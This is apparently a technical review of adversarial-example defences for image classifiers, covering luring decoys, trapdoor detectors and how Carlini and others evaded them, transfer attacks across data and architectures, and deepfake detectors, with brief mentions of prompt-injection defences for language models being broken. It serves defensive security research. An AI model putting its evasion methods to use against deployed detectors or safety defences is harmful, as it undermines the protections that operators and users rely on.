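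None of the three is a separately trained classifier, although the retrained stack comes close. A defender could train a second ordinary network as a decoy and let attackers probe it. Unlike the luring decoy, which contains all of $M$'s weights, this network would share none of them. Without a comparison to such a network, we can't tell whether luring protects $M$ better than the simplest alternative.

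### How the attacks worked

The tests used three kinds of attack on the decoy. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) has access to the decoy's scores but not its gradient, which it estimates from pairs of queries. It picks a random direction $r$, moves the image a small distance $\eta$ forwards and backwards along it, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\eta r) - L(x-\eta r)}{2\eta}\; r.$$

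The attack averages many such estimates and then changes the image as an ordinary gradient attack would. A second attack, ECO, also uses only the scores. Both attacks follow the decoy's loss, as the defender intends, no matter how precise they are.

The third attack uses the decoy's exact gradient. Bernhard and colleagues ran several attacks designed to transfer well and reported the most successful result as MIM-W, where MIM is the momentum method. Nobody with only black-box access could run these attacks, but they are a stricter test in case someone later finds a much better way to estimate the gradient.

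### Results on house numbers

The most detailed results are for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten classes, one per digit. The table shows $M$'s accuracy under attack, followed by DAC, at a perturbation budget of 0.08 on pixel values from 0 to 1. This budget is large, about 20/255.

| Attack | Stack | Autoencoder | Imitation | Luring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 13% / 15% | 6% / 6% | 23% / 28% | 94% / 96% |
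| ECO | 3% / 7% | 9% / 9% | 29% / 32% | 84% / 86% |
| MIM-W | 3% / 6% | 1% / 2% | 6% / 13% | 48% / 67% |

The luring loss clearly protects $M$ better than an added network alone does. Under the strongest attacks, $M$ kept 48% accuracy, compared with 6% for the best control. MIM-W fooled the decoy every time at this budget, so $M$'s accuracy here equals the IAR, and the DAC equals the DR.

Comparing the two outputs added another 19 points. $M$ misclassified 52% of the images, and the decoy gave a different label for more than a third of those. In the imitation control, $M$ misclassified 94%, and the comparison caught only 7 of those 94 points. So luring also makes the models less likely to fail in the same way when both fail. Even so, about a third of the attacked images fooled both models in the same way and would have gone undetected.

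At a smaller budget of 0.03, the imitation control kept 67% accuracy under SPSA, although it had not been trained to resist attacks. The luring decoy kept 96%. Without the controls, a defender would have credited all of that accuracy to the loss function.

The separation also weakens as the perturbations grow. Under MIM-W, $M$'s accuracy fell from 81% at a budget of 0.03 to 58% at 0.06 and 48% at 0.08. Under SPSA, it fell only from 96% to 94% as the budget grew. The difference suggests that attacks tuned for transfer find some perturbations that work against both the decoy and $M$.

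### Results on harder images

On CIFAR-10, at half that budget (0.04, or about 10/255), $M$ kept 18% accuracy with luring and 13% with the best control. The gain was 5 points, compared with 42 on SVHN. It was smaller even though photographs of animals and vehicles offer many cues, which might have made it easier for the decoy to find alternative features, while a house number offers few beyond the shape of the digit and its contrast with the wall. Perhaps the decoy has to preserve so many features to get the labels right that most of $M$'s weaknesses remain in it.

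In the luring test, the source model contains the target, $M$, which makes transfer much easier than in the transfer tests of other defences, where the source model had its own weights. Without $P$, the attacker would be running a white-box attack on $M$. The 18% is therefore not comparable with the accuracies of those defences.

Bernhard and colleagues also tested luring on ImageNet, using it to protect MobileNetV2 and comparing it with the imitation control. The table again gives $M$'s accuracy under MIM-W, followed by DAC.

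| Budget | Imitation | Luring |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 23% / 35% | 40% / 55% |
| 5/255 | 15% / 25% | 28% / 43% |
| 6/255 | 8% / 18% | 18% / 33% |

The method works at ImageNet scale, but its accuracy advantage shrinks from 17 points to 10 as the perturbation budget rises, and the largest budget is still below the common 8/255. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes are similar breeds of dog. Moving $M$'s second-ranked class down the ranking may do little if the second and third classes are both terriers and the same perturbation leads to both. That would be consistent with the smaller gains, though nobody has tested it.

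### What ordinary users lose

$M$ stays frozen, so its clean accuracy doesn't change. The decoy's clean accuracy is somewhat lower because $P$ isn't perfectly neutral. In the secure-system use, this affects only people who rely on the decoy. The detection system, however, rejects every legitimate image on which the two models disagree.

The two accuracies alone don't determine the number of such rejections. Suppose $M$ classifies 95% of clean images correctly and the decoy 93%. If the decoy makes all of $M$'s mistakes and a few more, the two might disagree on only 2% of images. If they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 12%. A defender therefore needs to know how often the two agree on clean images, as well as the fall in accuracy.

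Even a low rate of disagreement on legitimate images matters if attacks are rare. Among 100,000 submitted images, 100 might be attacks, and the models might disagree on 5% of the rest. If the system rejected 67 of the attacks, as under MIM-W on SVHN, it would also reject 4,995 legitimate images. Only about one rejection in 75 would be an attack, too few for the defender to treat each rejection as evidence of hostile intent.

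### Adding adversarial training

$P$ can go in front of any finished classifier, so $M$ can be an adversarially trained one. Bernhard and colleagues tried this combination and describe luring as compatible with defences that target white-box attacks and defences that clean the input.

It makes sense to combine luring with adversarial training because luring gives $M$ no resistance of its own, whereas adversarial training makes $M$ harder to fool, whichever model the attacker uses. In principle, a hardened $M$ should also make luring easier. If $M$ relies mainly on features that small perturbations can't change, $P$ only has to make the decoy depend on more fragile ones. In the cat and dog example, $M$ might rely on the shape of the ears while the decoy still relies on the faint pattern $u$, so an attack on $u$ would have almost no chance of fooling $M$.

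Adversarial training would also reduce the model's clean accuracy, and luring is attractive largely because it leaves a finished model's accuracy unchanged. To judge the combination, we would want to know how much luring adds to a model that is already adversarially trained, including against attacks that don't come from the decoy.

### An attacker who never meets the decoy

Most transfer attacks in the literature start from a public model or one that the attacker has trained. Such an attacker never sees the decoy, so it can't mislead them. In the secure-system use, the protected model is then an ordinary, undefended classifier.

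The linear example shows why. An independent source model trained on the same pictures might use both faint patterns, with a score of $5u + 5v$. In a cat picture, the attacker lowers each pattern by 0.15, to −0.05. The scores of $M$ and the decoy both fall to −0.5. The attack fools the protected model without any information from the defender, and the decoy gives the same wrong label.

The detection system might do better than the secure system against this attacker. An image that fools $M$ still has to fool the decoy in the same way, and if the two rely on different features, some attacks will fail on one of them. But $P$ was trained without perturbed images, so it is hard to predict how it would handle perturbations from another source. The main experiments don't test this case, because they craft every attack on the combination that contains $M$. Testing it would require only a few public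 source models, the existing decoys and the same three controls.

Luring therefore applies to a fairly narrow group of attackers: those who can query the decoy enough times to build an attack on it, and who choose to do so even though using public models would take less effort. That choice is most plausible for specialised tasks where no good public model exists and the attacker has no suitable training data.

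### An attacker who takes the decoy apart

The defense also assumes that the attacker can't get the decoy's weights. The decoy is $P$ followed by the unchanged model $M$, so anyone with the weights can remove $P$ and run a white-box attack on $M$, the model the defender wanted to protect.

This makes it risky to deploy the decoy on devices that attackers can buy. Bernhard and colleagues mention both cloud services, where the weights stay on the defender's servers, and embedded systems, where the model runs on a chip inside the product. In an embedded system, every customer gets a copy of $M$, and the defender has to rely on the hardware to keep it secret. Bernhard also co-wrote a 2021 review of threats to the confidentiality of embedded neural networks, so the group knew the problem well. If extraction is a realistic threat, a separately trained decoy would be safer because it wouldn't contain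 the protected model's weights.

### Would knowing the loss help?

An attacker could also know about luring without having any weights. Bernhard and colleagues argue that knowing the loss would not help such an attacker. Their argument has some merit, because the loss depends on $M$'s second-ranked class for each image, which the attacker can't read from the decoy's outputs. The attacker also can't reverse the training of $P$ or compute $M$'s gradient from the formula.

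But an attacker who knows that the decoy is misleading doesn't need to reverse anything. They can use a different source model to attack the secure system, and the defence then has no effect.

The attacker may also be able to guess $M$'s second-ranked class if the service returns scores, because the loss pushes that class down the decoy's ranking. For example, an ordinary digit classifier often ranks 9 second for a picture of a 4. If the decoy ranks 9 last for many such pictures, $M$ probably ranked it second. The attacker could then run a targeted attack towards 9 on their own source model, since 9 is likely the class that $M$ is most easily fooled into predicting.

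To get past the detection system, the attacker could attack the decoy and some independent models together. They would choose a wrong label $t$, take $K$ source models $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and solve

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(M(P(x+\delta)),\, t\big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_k(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where each $L$ is computed from the model's scores. SPSA can estimate the gradient of the first term through queries, and the attacker can compute the rest exactly. The first term makes the decoy predict $t$, and the others look for a perturbation that $M$ is likely to share.

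An attacker can also make use of rejections. The detection system returns a label only when both models agree on it, so an attacker can treat the whole system as a single black box. They could start with a picture that the system accepts as the wrong class and move it gradually towards the picture they want to disguise, keeping only the steps that the system still accepts as that class. Attacks that rely only on labels already work this way. This approach needs many queries, but it doesn't use the decoy's misleading scores.

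Any of these attacks could fail, and the SVHN results suggest that some might need large perturbations. But they are adaptive attacks in the ordinary sense, and the argument about the loss doesn't rule them out, because it shows only that one piece of knowledge is of limited use to an attacker.

Aiming for prediction neutrality also helps attackers train a new source model, because the more closely the decoy agrees with $M$ on ordinary images, the better its answers serve as labels. An attacker who has images but no labels can submit them to the decoy and train a source model on its answers. This model will imitate $M$'s decisions on ordinary images, and may learn features that $M$ uses and the decoy doesn't.

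*The best defense is a good offense* (Kilcher and Hofmann, 2017) describes an older defence against this kind of copying, which slightly changes the probabilities that a model returns for each query so that an attacker can't train a useful copy on them. The paper reports that ordinary use of the model doesn't suffer. A defender could in principle combine the two ideas, but an attacker who already has labelled data or a public model doesn't need the target's answers.

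### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the luring experiments or an attack designed specifically against the defense. The 2021 slides propose future work on versions that would withstand attackers with partial or full access, but Bernhard's list of publications includes no follow-up. Almost all the evidence for luring therefore comes from its inventors, and the lack of a published break is only weak evidence that the defense works, because few people seem to have tried to break it.

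Other defenses also mislead attackers. Trapdoored models contain planted weaknesses that attract attacks. The more recent *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shapes the gradient information that an attacker can recover from a model's scores. It lowered the success rates of four query attacks on two datasets without reducing clean accuracy, and it remained effective against adaptive attacks. It adds about 15% to the time per image, much less than running a classifier twice. But it targets attackers who build their images from the model's scores, so an attack made entirely on another model would bypass it too.

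## Independent attacks on published defences

The lack of a published attack on luring is not reassuring, because most defences have failed against their first determined attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten detection methods in early work, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and then all thirteen in a set published between 2018 and 2020. Adversarial training and certified defences have held up. Certified defences prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, but that size is typically too small to cover larger perturbations that a person still wouldn't notice.

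Many of these attackers had the target's weights, which a transfer attacker lacks, so their successes don't necessarily show that a defence is inadequate if it only has to stop transfer attacks.

### Why the designers' own tests fall short

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but some had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to theirs, and others had stopped the attack too soon. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by using known techniques more carefully.

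One of the thirteen, ensemble diversity, trains several networks to disagree about which wrong labels are most likely, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

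| Attack on ensemble diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' version, ten small steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second algorithm on the remaining images | 5% |
| The second algorithm, repeated | 0% |

The designers could have made any of the first few changes in an afternoon. But designers have little reason to keep trying once their attack fails, because they can then publish the defence, while an opponent has nothing to publish until an attack succeeds.

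Designers also tend to adjust a defence until the attacks they know stop working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, and compares running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. An attack that helped shape the defence is more like training data, and its failure is weak evidence that the next attack will fail.

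Tramèr and colleagues broke two more defences that rely on differences between models. The first trains each network to split the classes into two groups, using a different split for each network, so that their combined answers work like an error-correcting code. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The second, EMPIR, combines networks that store numbers at different levels of precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and full access to the ensemble. The results prove that some perturbations fool enough of the networks at once, but not that an attacker without the weights would find them.

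### A weakness planted on purpose

Luring sends the attacker to a decoy, whereas trapdoors put the lure inside the protected model. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues plant a weakness that is easier to find than the natural ones, then check every input for signs that someone has used it. To protect a label, the defender does the following:

1. Choose a pattern, such as five small squares of random noise, and blend it faintly into some of the training images.
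2. Give those images the protected label, whatever they show.
3. Train the model on the altered and ordinary images together.
4. Run many images with the pattern through the model and average the activations in its last hidden layer. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
5. In use, compare each input's activations with the signature for the predicted label, and reject the input if they are too similar.

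If $\Delta$ is the pattern and $y_t$ the protected label, training minimizes

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x+\Delta, y_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model learns the trapdoor. The detector rejects an input when

$$\cos\big(h(x),\, s_\Delta\big) > \phi .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the input's activations, $s_\Delta$ is the signature, and $\phi$ is a threshold the defender sets to allow a chosen rate of false alarms.

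An attacker who wants the model to read a stop sign as a speed limit follows the gradient that lowers the loss for "speed limit". Training has already made that loss very low for any image with the pattern, so the search tends to move towards perturbations that produce activations similar to the pattern's.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the faces of 1,283 people. With every label protected and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of attacked images in every case. Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, but that figure does not count the 5% of clean images that the detector rejects.

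Shan and colleagues prove that a perturbation which reproduces the trapdoor's activations will fool the model, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved an attacker's search must find such a perturbation.

Some of their tests use attacks crafted on another model. In one, the attacker trains a source model on labels obtained by querying a trapdoored traffic-sign model. The source model learned the trapdoor too, and the detector caught over 95% of the resulting attacks. In another, the attacker removes the trapdoors from a copy of the model and uses that copy as the source. The detector caught only 7% of these attacks on traffic signs, but across the datasets at most 6.7% of attacks produced the attacker's target label on the trapdoored model. When the source was the original model, before the defender added trapdoors, at most 3% produced the target label.

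Shan and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that attackers gain nothing by rebuilding the original model. They tested targeted attacks, and producing one chosen label is much harder than causing any error. They also used standard attacks, without the techniques that later researchers developed to improve transfer. Finally, they did not run the same attacks between two ordinary models trained separately, where the attacks might have failed nearly as often.

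### The break and the reply

Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini early access to their code. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that the basic version of the defence failed completely. He used the model's weights to search for images that fooled the classifier without resembling the signature. The perturbations stayed within the original budget, and the detector caught none of the images, even when set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate. Keeping the signature secret didn't help, because an attacker with the weights can estimate it.

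The whole attack took two and a half hours. Shan and colleagues had already tried an attack with the same objective against the same defence and reported that it failed, and Carlini could not explain why. These opposite results are a strong case for outside testing.

Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and conceded that the attacks break the basic design. They tried two repairs. Planting several trapdoors per label helped only slightly. The other repair computes the signature from a secret random sample of neurons, which the defender can change at any time. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the trapdoors succeeded nearly 90% of the time, and sampling 5% of the neurons cut that to about 40%. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary.

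Carlini did not test the repaired version, so the break was only partial. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked a version that leaves a random sample of neurons out of the signature. Its attack images for CIFAR-10, made with a budget of 8/255, evaded the detector, and the defence's designers confirmed the result.

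A recent defence reuses the planted weakness to protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The designers' own adaptive attack, described in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%, still far above the 0.3% without the defence. With ten times as much weight on avoiding detection, the attack lowered accuracy only to 34.7%, so testing that setting alone would have made the defence look 7.5 points stronger.

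### Nine defences without access to the weights

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) ran a test closer to the transfer setting. They attacked nine published defences with adversarial examples made on a small convolutional source model and compared each result with the result for an undefended network.

The evaluation covered two kinds of attacker. The pure transfer attacker trains the source model on the original images and labels and never queries the defended model. The querying attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training images, discards their labels and queries the defended model for new ones. It then adds slightly altered copies of the images, labels those the same way and retrains the source model. Over four rounds, the training set grows to 400,000 images for an attacker with all the CIFAR-10 training data, or 4,000 for one with 1% of it.

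The querying attacker that Mahmood and colleagues call adaptive follows the same procedure against every defence and doesn't exploit how each one works. An attack designed for a specific defence could therefore be more effective.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted momentum attack for the undefended network and six of the defences. The last column gives the difference from the undefended network when the querying attacker has all the training data.

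| Defence | Clean accuracy | Pure transfer | Querying, 1% of data | Querying, all data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 79.3% | 25.9% | |
| Buffer zones, eight networks | 75.7% | 89.2% | 99.3% | 92.6% | +66.7 |
| Buffer zones, two networks | 85.1% | 69.9% | 89.6% | 75.2% | +49.3 |
| Noise test | 71.4% | 61.7% | 89.7% | 57.8% | +31.9 |
| Four random transformations | 75.1% | 44.5% | 73.3% | 44.3% | +18.4 |
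| Error-correcting codes | 89.1% | 38.1% | 93.3% | 22.9% | −3.0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 94.3% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 14.7% | −11.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 87.5% | 38.5% | 77.5% | 13.5% | −12.4 |

Buffer zones runs several networks, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects the image unless they all agree. The noise test from *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to the image and checks for suspicious changes in the scores. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker.

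Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10. Seven also gained less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, though not the same seven. On Fashion-MNIST, buffer zones gained 81 points but lost 16 points of clean accuracy, and six random transformations gained 31 points but lost 15. The noise test gained only about 2 points. No defence gained much on either dataset without a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

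The eight-network version of buffer zones appears more accurate under attack than on clean images because rejecting an image counts as a success if the image is an attack and as an error if it is clean. A system that rejected every image would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images, so the two columns need to be read together.

Training data helped the attacker more than queries did. An attacker with all the training images and no queries cut the undefended network's accuracy to 38.4%, while one with 500 images and thousands of queries left it at 79.3%. Querying also helped an attacker who already had all the data, except against buffer zones. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejections deprive the attacker of labels, because their attacker discards every rejected image. They leave open whether an attacker could learn from the rejections.

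The best result, for buffer zones, is also not independent, because Mahmood and van Dijk helped invent that defence. The study included no attack designed to exploit how buffer zones work, such as a search for perturbations that survive many different transformations.

Four of these defences are also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke with full access. Three of them, the two ensembles and k-winners-take-all, also did no better than an undefended network against the strongest querying attacker on CIFAR-10. The fourth, the noise test, gained 32 points against an attacker without the weights, even though Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its detection rate to 0%. A white-box break is therefore a reason to doubt a defence against transfer attacks, but not proof that it will fail against them.

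### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, defences still do much worse against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. When the page was compressed as a JPEG, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. When noise was added instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but the drops are too big to be chance.

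Knowing the defence doesn't always produce a better attack, however. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks that hide instructions in text a language model reads, and compares adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in 24 combinations of defence and attack algorithm. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16. In others, text optimized on the undefended model worked better against the defended model than text optimized on the defended model itself. A defence can make the attacker's search harder without removing the weakness, so a tester should run both kinds of attack.

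In language-model security, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. Re-tests of black-box image defences are less common. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) bypasses a published defence that alters a model's scores to mislead query attacks, and describes adaptive attacks in black-box settings as largely underexplored.

Part of the reason may be that these attacks take skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences. An agent that did this well could help designers test their defences against attacks before publishing.

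### What carries over to luring and feature randomisation

The arguments for trapdoors and luring share a gap. Both defences make one direction attractive to the attacker, but an attacker who knows this can search in other directions. Carlini's attack did so by measuring how closely an image resembled the trapdoor signature, which required the model's weights at every step. An attacker facing luring can't make this measurement because the protected model's outputs stay hidden.

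An attacker could build a private copy of the luring defence by training their own classifier and using the published loss to train a decoy for it, then search for perturbations that fool both. Attacks using private copies considerably weakened MAPE, the cleaning defence. Whether they would work against luring depends on how closely one classifier-decoy pair resembles another, which nobody has measured.

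Two of the results above favour luring. First, the source model trained on a trapdoored model's labels inherited its trapdoor, so a source trained on a decoy's labels might also inherit the decoy's misleading features. That evidence comes from one traffic-sign task. Second, buffer zones, which reject images when models disagree, as luring's detection system does, gained 49 points with only two networks. But those networks were trained separately, while a luring decoy contains the model it protects and probably shares more of its weaknesses.

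The honeypot break is more directly relevant to feature randomisation, because in published tests of that defence the attacker already knows the convolutional network's weights and lacks little more than the choice of features. Shan and colleagues' repair similarly hides a random sample of neurons, but it still let about 40% of attacks through. The 2021 attack then evaded a detector that used a random sample of neurons, which makes it more likely that an attacker could beat feature randomisation by averaging over many subsets of features.

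In a trapdoored model, the secret random sample affects only the detector, and the attacker can still see the whole classifier. Feature randomisation instead makes the classifier itself depend on a secret, so the attacker has to fool a model they can only approximate.

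## Adversarial training when data and models differ

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker and defender trained their models on the same data. Real attackers often have to collect their own, because companies seldom publish their training sets. Attacks should transfer less well when the data differ. But the difference can also hurt the defender, since adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks on images like those in its training set.

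### Sources trained on other images

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, ran an early test with separate data. They merged some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones to make two datasets, A and B, with 15 classes each. Ten classes appear in both, with different photographs in each. The "bird" class has jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B.

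The source was always a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 16/255, and used images that both models classified correctly. One was a momentum attack, and the other also made the image's features in five of the source's inner layers resemble those of the chosen class. The table shows how often each attack caused any error, then how often it produced the chosen label.

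| Source's data → target's data | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| B → B | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
| A → B | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet → B | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |
| A → all of ImageNet | 29.2% / 0.9% | 59.3% / 12.6% |

When the source was trained on different photographs from the target, its attacks were less able to make the target output a chosen label but caused almost as many errors. Training the source on different classes reduced transfer more. Attacks from a source trained on all of ImageNet, including B's photographs, transferred less well to targets trained on B than attacks from a source trained on A, which contains none of those photographs. All these targets were trained normally, so the experiment measures how well attacks transfer across datasets but not whether a defence does.

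### The DUMB framework

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into the same problem when they tried to test large technology companies' models through their public interfaces. They needed to train a source model but did not know what data the companies had used. Their framework, DUMB, covers three things an attacker may get wrong: the dataset source, the model architecture and the class balance (the share of training examples in each class). Class balance can differ even when the attacker and defender use the same dataset, because defenders often add or remove examples when one class, such as spam, is rare.

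| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | The attacker has obtained details of the target, or both sides use the standard data and model |
| C2 | same | same | different | The defender has rebalanced a standard dataset |
| C3 | same | different | same | The defender has chosen another of several good models |
| C4 | same | different | different | The defender has done both |
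| C5 | different | same | same | Each side has collected its own data for a naturally balanced task |
| C6 | different | same | different | Each side has collected its own data, in different proportions |
| C7 | different | different | same | Each side has its own data and its own model |
| C8 | different | different | different | The attacker matches nothing |

To test these cases, Alecci and colleagues collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, which were telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, at four levels of class balance, which gave 72 models. They then ran seven standard attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. The perturbations could be large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

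Architecture made the clearest difference. All the attacks did better in the cases with a shared architecture, including C5 and C6, where the data came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most of the standard attacks had little success, and simple edits sometimes did more damage. The translation-invariant attack by Dong and colleagues, which blurs the gradient, was the most effective. It succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases against the models that distinguish men from women.

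Class balance also mattered. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, the translation-invariant attack easily made the target misclassify images of that class as the other, but rarely the reverse. This is probably because a model trained on few examples of one class is biased towards the other. The effect would favour the attacker in malware detection, where malicious samples are often the rare class.

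The separate test of dataset source is less informative. It compares attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both involve a mismatch, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a mismatch lowers the attack success rate.

### The same tests on hardened models

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the experiment with hardened targets. For each combination of data, architecture and balance, they trained ten models, one ordinary and nine hardened in different ways. This gave 240 targets per task and about 130,000 tests in all. They trained each hardened model from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% altered images.

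Six of the nine training methods used gradient attacks: one-step attacks, PGD, both together, attacks made with other architectures, or attacks that grew stronger during training. Only one of the six, which the paper calls adaptive training, generated new attacks against the model as it trained. The other five used stored samples, as MPA fine-tuning does. The remaining three methods used random noise or simple edits.

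Hardening had little effect on performance on ordinary images. Marchiori and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. Eight methods changed the average score by less than 0.2%, but training on one-step attacks and PGD together lowered it by 4.26%.

To measure the benefit, they define an attack mitigation rate (AMR):

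$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{hardened}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate, measured here only on images the model classified correctly before the attack. If hardening cuts the ASR from 50% to 10%, the AMR is 80%. If the ASR rises from 2% to 3%, the AMR is −50%, even though the attack still rarely succeeds.

Adaptive training did best, with an AMR of up to 96.69% on the bikes and motorbikes task. Its AMR was often above 60% against attacks that had fooled the ordinary model more than 60% of the time. Hardening generally helped most when source and target shared an architecture. On the men and women task, which was the hardest, hardening helped much less when the data came from different search engines.

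The AMR was negative in 20.53% of the tests, meaning that the attack fooled the hardened model more often than the ordinary one. Marchiori and colleagues write that C4 and C8 had the highest rates of these failures, but the percentages they report are shares of all failures, and those two cases contain half of the tests. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that the overall rate of 20.53% applies to the gradient attacks.

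| Case | Share of failures | Share of tests | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 8% |
| C2 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 12% |
| C3 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 27% |
| C4 | 32.0% | 25.0% | 26% |
| C5 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 11% |
| C6 | 7.4% | 12.5% | 12% |
| C7 | 9.8% | 8.3% | 24% |
| C8 | 28.7% | 25.0% | 24% |

The failure rate roughly doubled when the architectures differed but hardly changed when the dataset sources did. However, attacks across architectures were weak to begin with, and 72.53% of the failures involved attacks that had fooled the ordinary model less than 20% of the time. The original DUMB tests used sets of only 300 images, so a handful of extra mistakes can produce a very negative AMR. Attacks that had succeeded more than 40% of the time account for under 8% of the failures, and their success rate rose by only about 3% to 6% of its original value. DUMBer therefore gives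 defenders little reason to fear that hardening will make a strong attack more successful.

### Deepfake detectors

The deepfake results are more worrying. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to five detectors of manipulated faces:

- Xception, a convolutional network that often serves as a baseline.
- UCF, which separates the traces common to all forgery methods from those of one method.
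- RECCE, which learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them.
- SPSL, which looks for distortions in an image's frequencies.
- SRM, which combines the picture with its fine-grained noise.

They trained all five on FaceForensics++, a set of real videos and fakes made by four methods. They tested them on other videos from that set and on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. The attacks were one-step FGSM, four-step PGD, and FPBA, which was designed to fool detectors of AI-generated images by changing pixels and frequencies. All had a perturbation budget of 9/255.

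Serrano and colleagues trained the hardened detectors from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images, as in DUMBer. They varied the attacks used in that 20% and whether the attacks came from one source architecture or several. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks.

| Attacks in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, different architecture |
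|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several sources | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several sources | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several sources | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
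| All three, several sources | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

All eight kinds of adversarial training helped a great deal on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF, six of them made the detectors easier to fool when the architectures matched, and four did so when the architectures differed. Training on FGSM did the most harm, raising the attack success rate by 13 and 10 points respectively. Only training on FPBA lowered the success rate in both cases, by at most 7 points.

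The study also reports AMRs, but these sometimes contradict the average success rates, which are the safer guide. With PGD training, the average success rate on Celeb-DF rose from 53.0% to 58.4% for matching architectures, yet the reported AMR is +10.3%, probably because the study averages the AMRs of individual tests. If hardening cuts one attack's success from 80% to 60% and raises another's from 20% to 30%, the average success rate falls from 50% to 45%, but the average AMR is −12.5%.

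### What changed between the two datasets

Serrano and colleagues conclude from the success rates of around 50% on Celeb-DF that an attacker doesn't need the defender's data. Their experiment can't support this, because the source and target models had all trained on FaceForensics++ and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. In this experiment, C5 and C7 mean that both models face unfamiliar images, whereas in the original DUMB framework they mean that the attacker trained on other data.

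Mamede and colleagues varied the source model's training data, but only with undefended detectors. Training the source and target on the same data raised transfer success by only 3 points under AutoAttack, far less than under their other attack. An attacker without the target's training data may therefore lose little or a lot of transfer success, depending on the attack.

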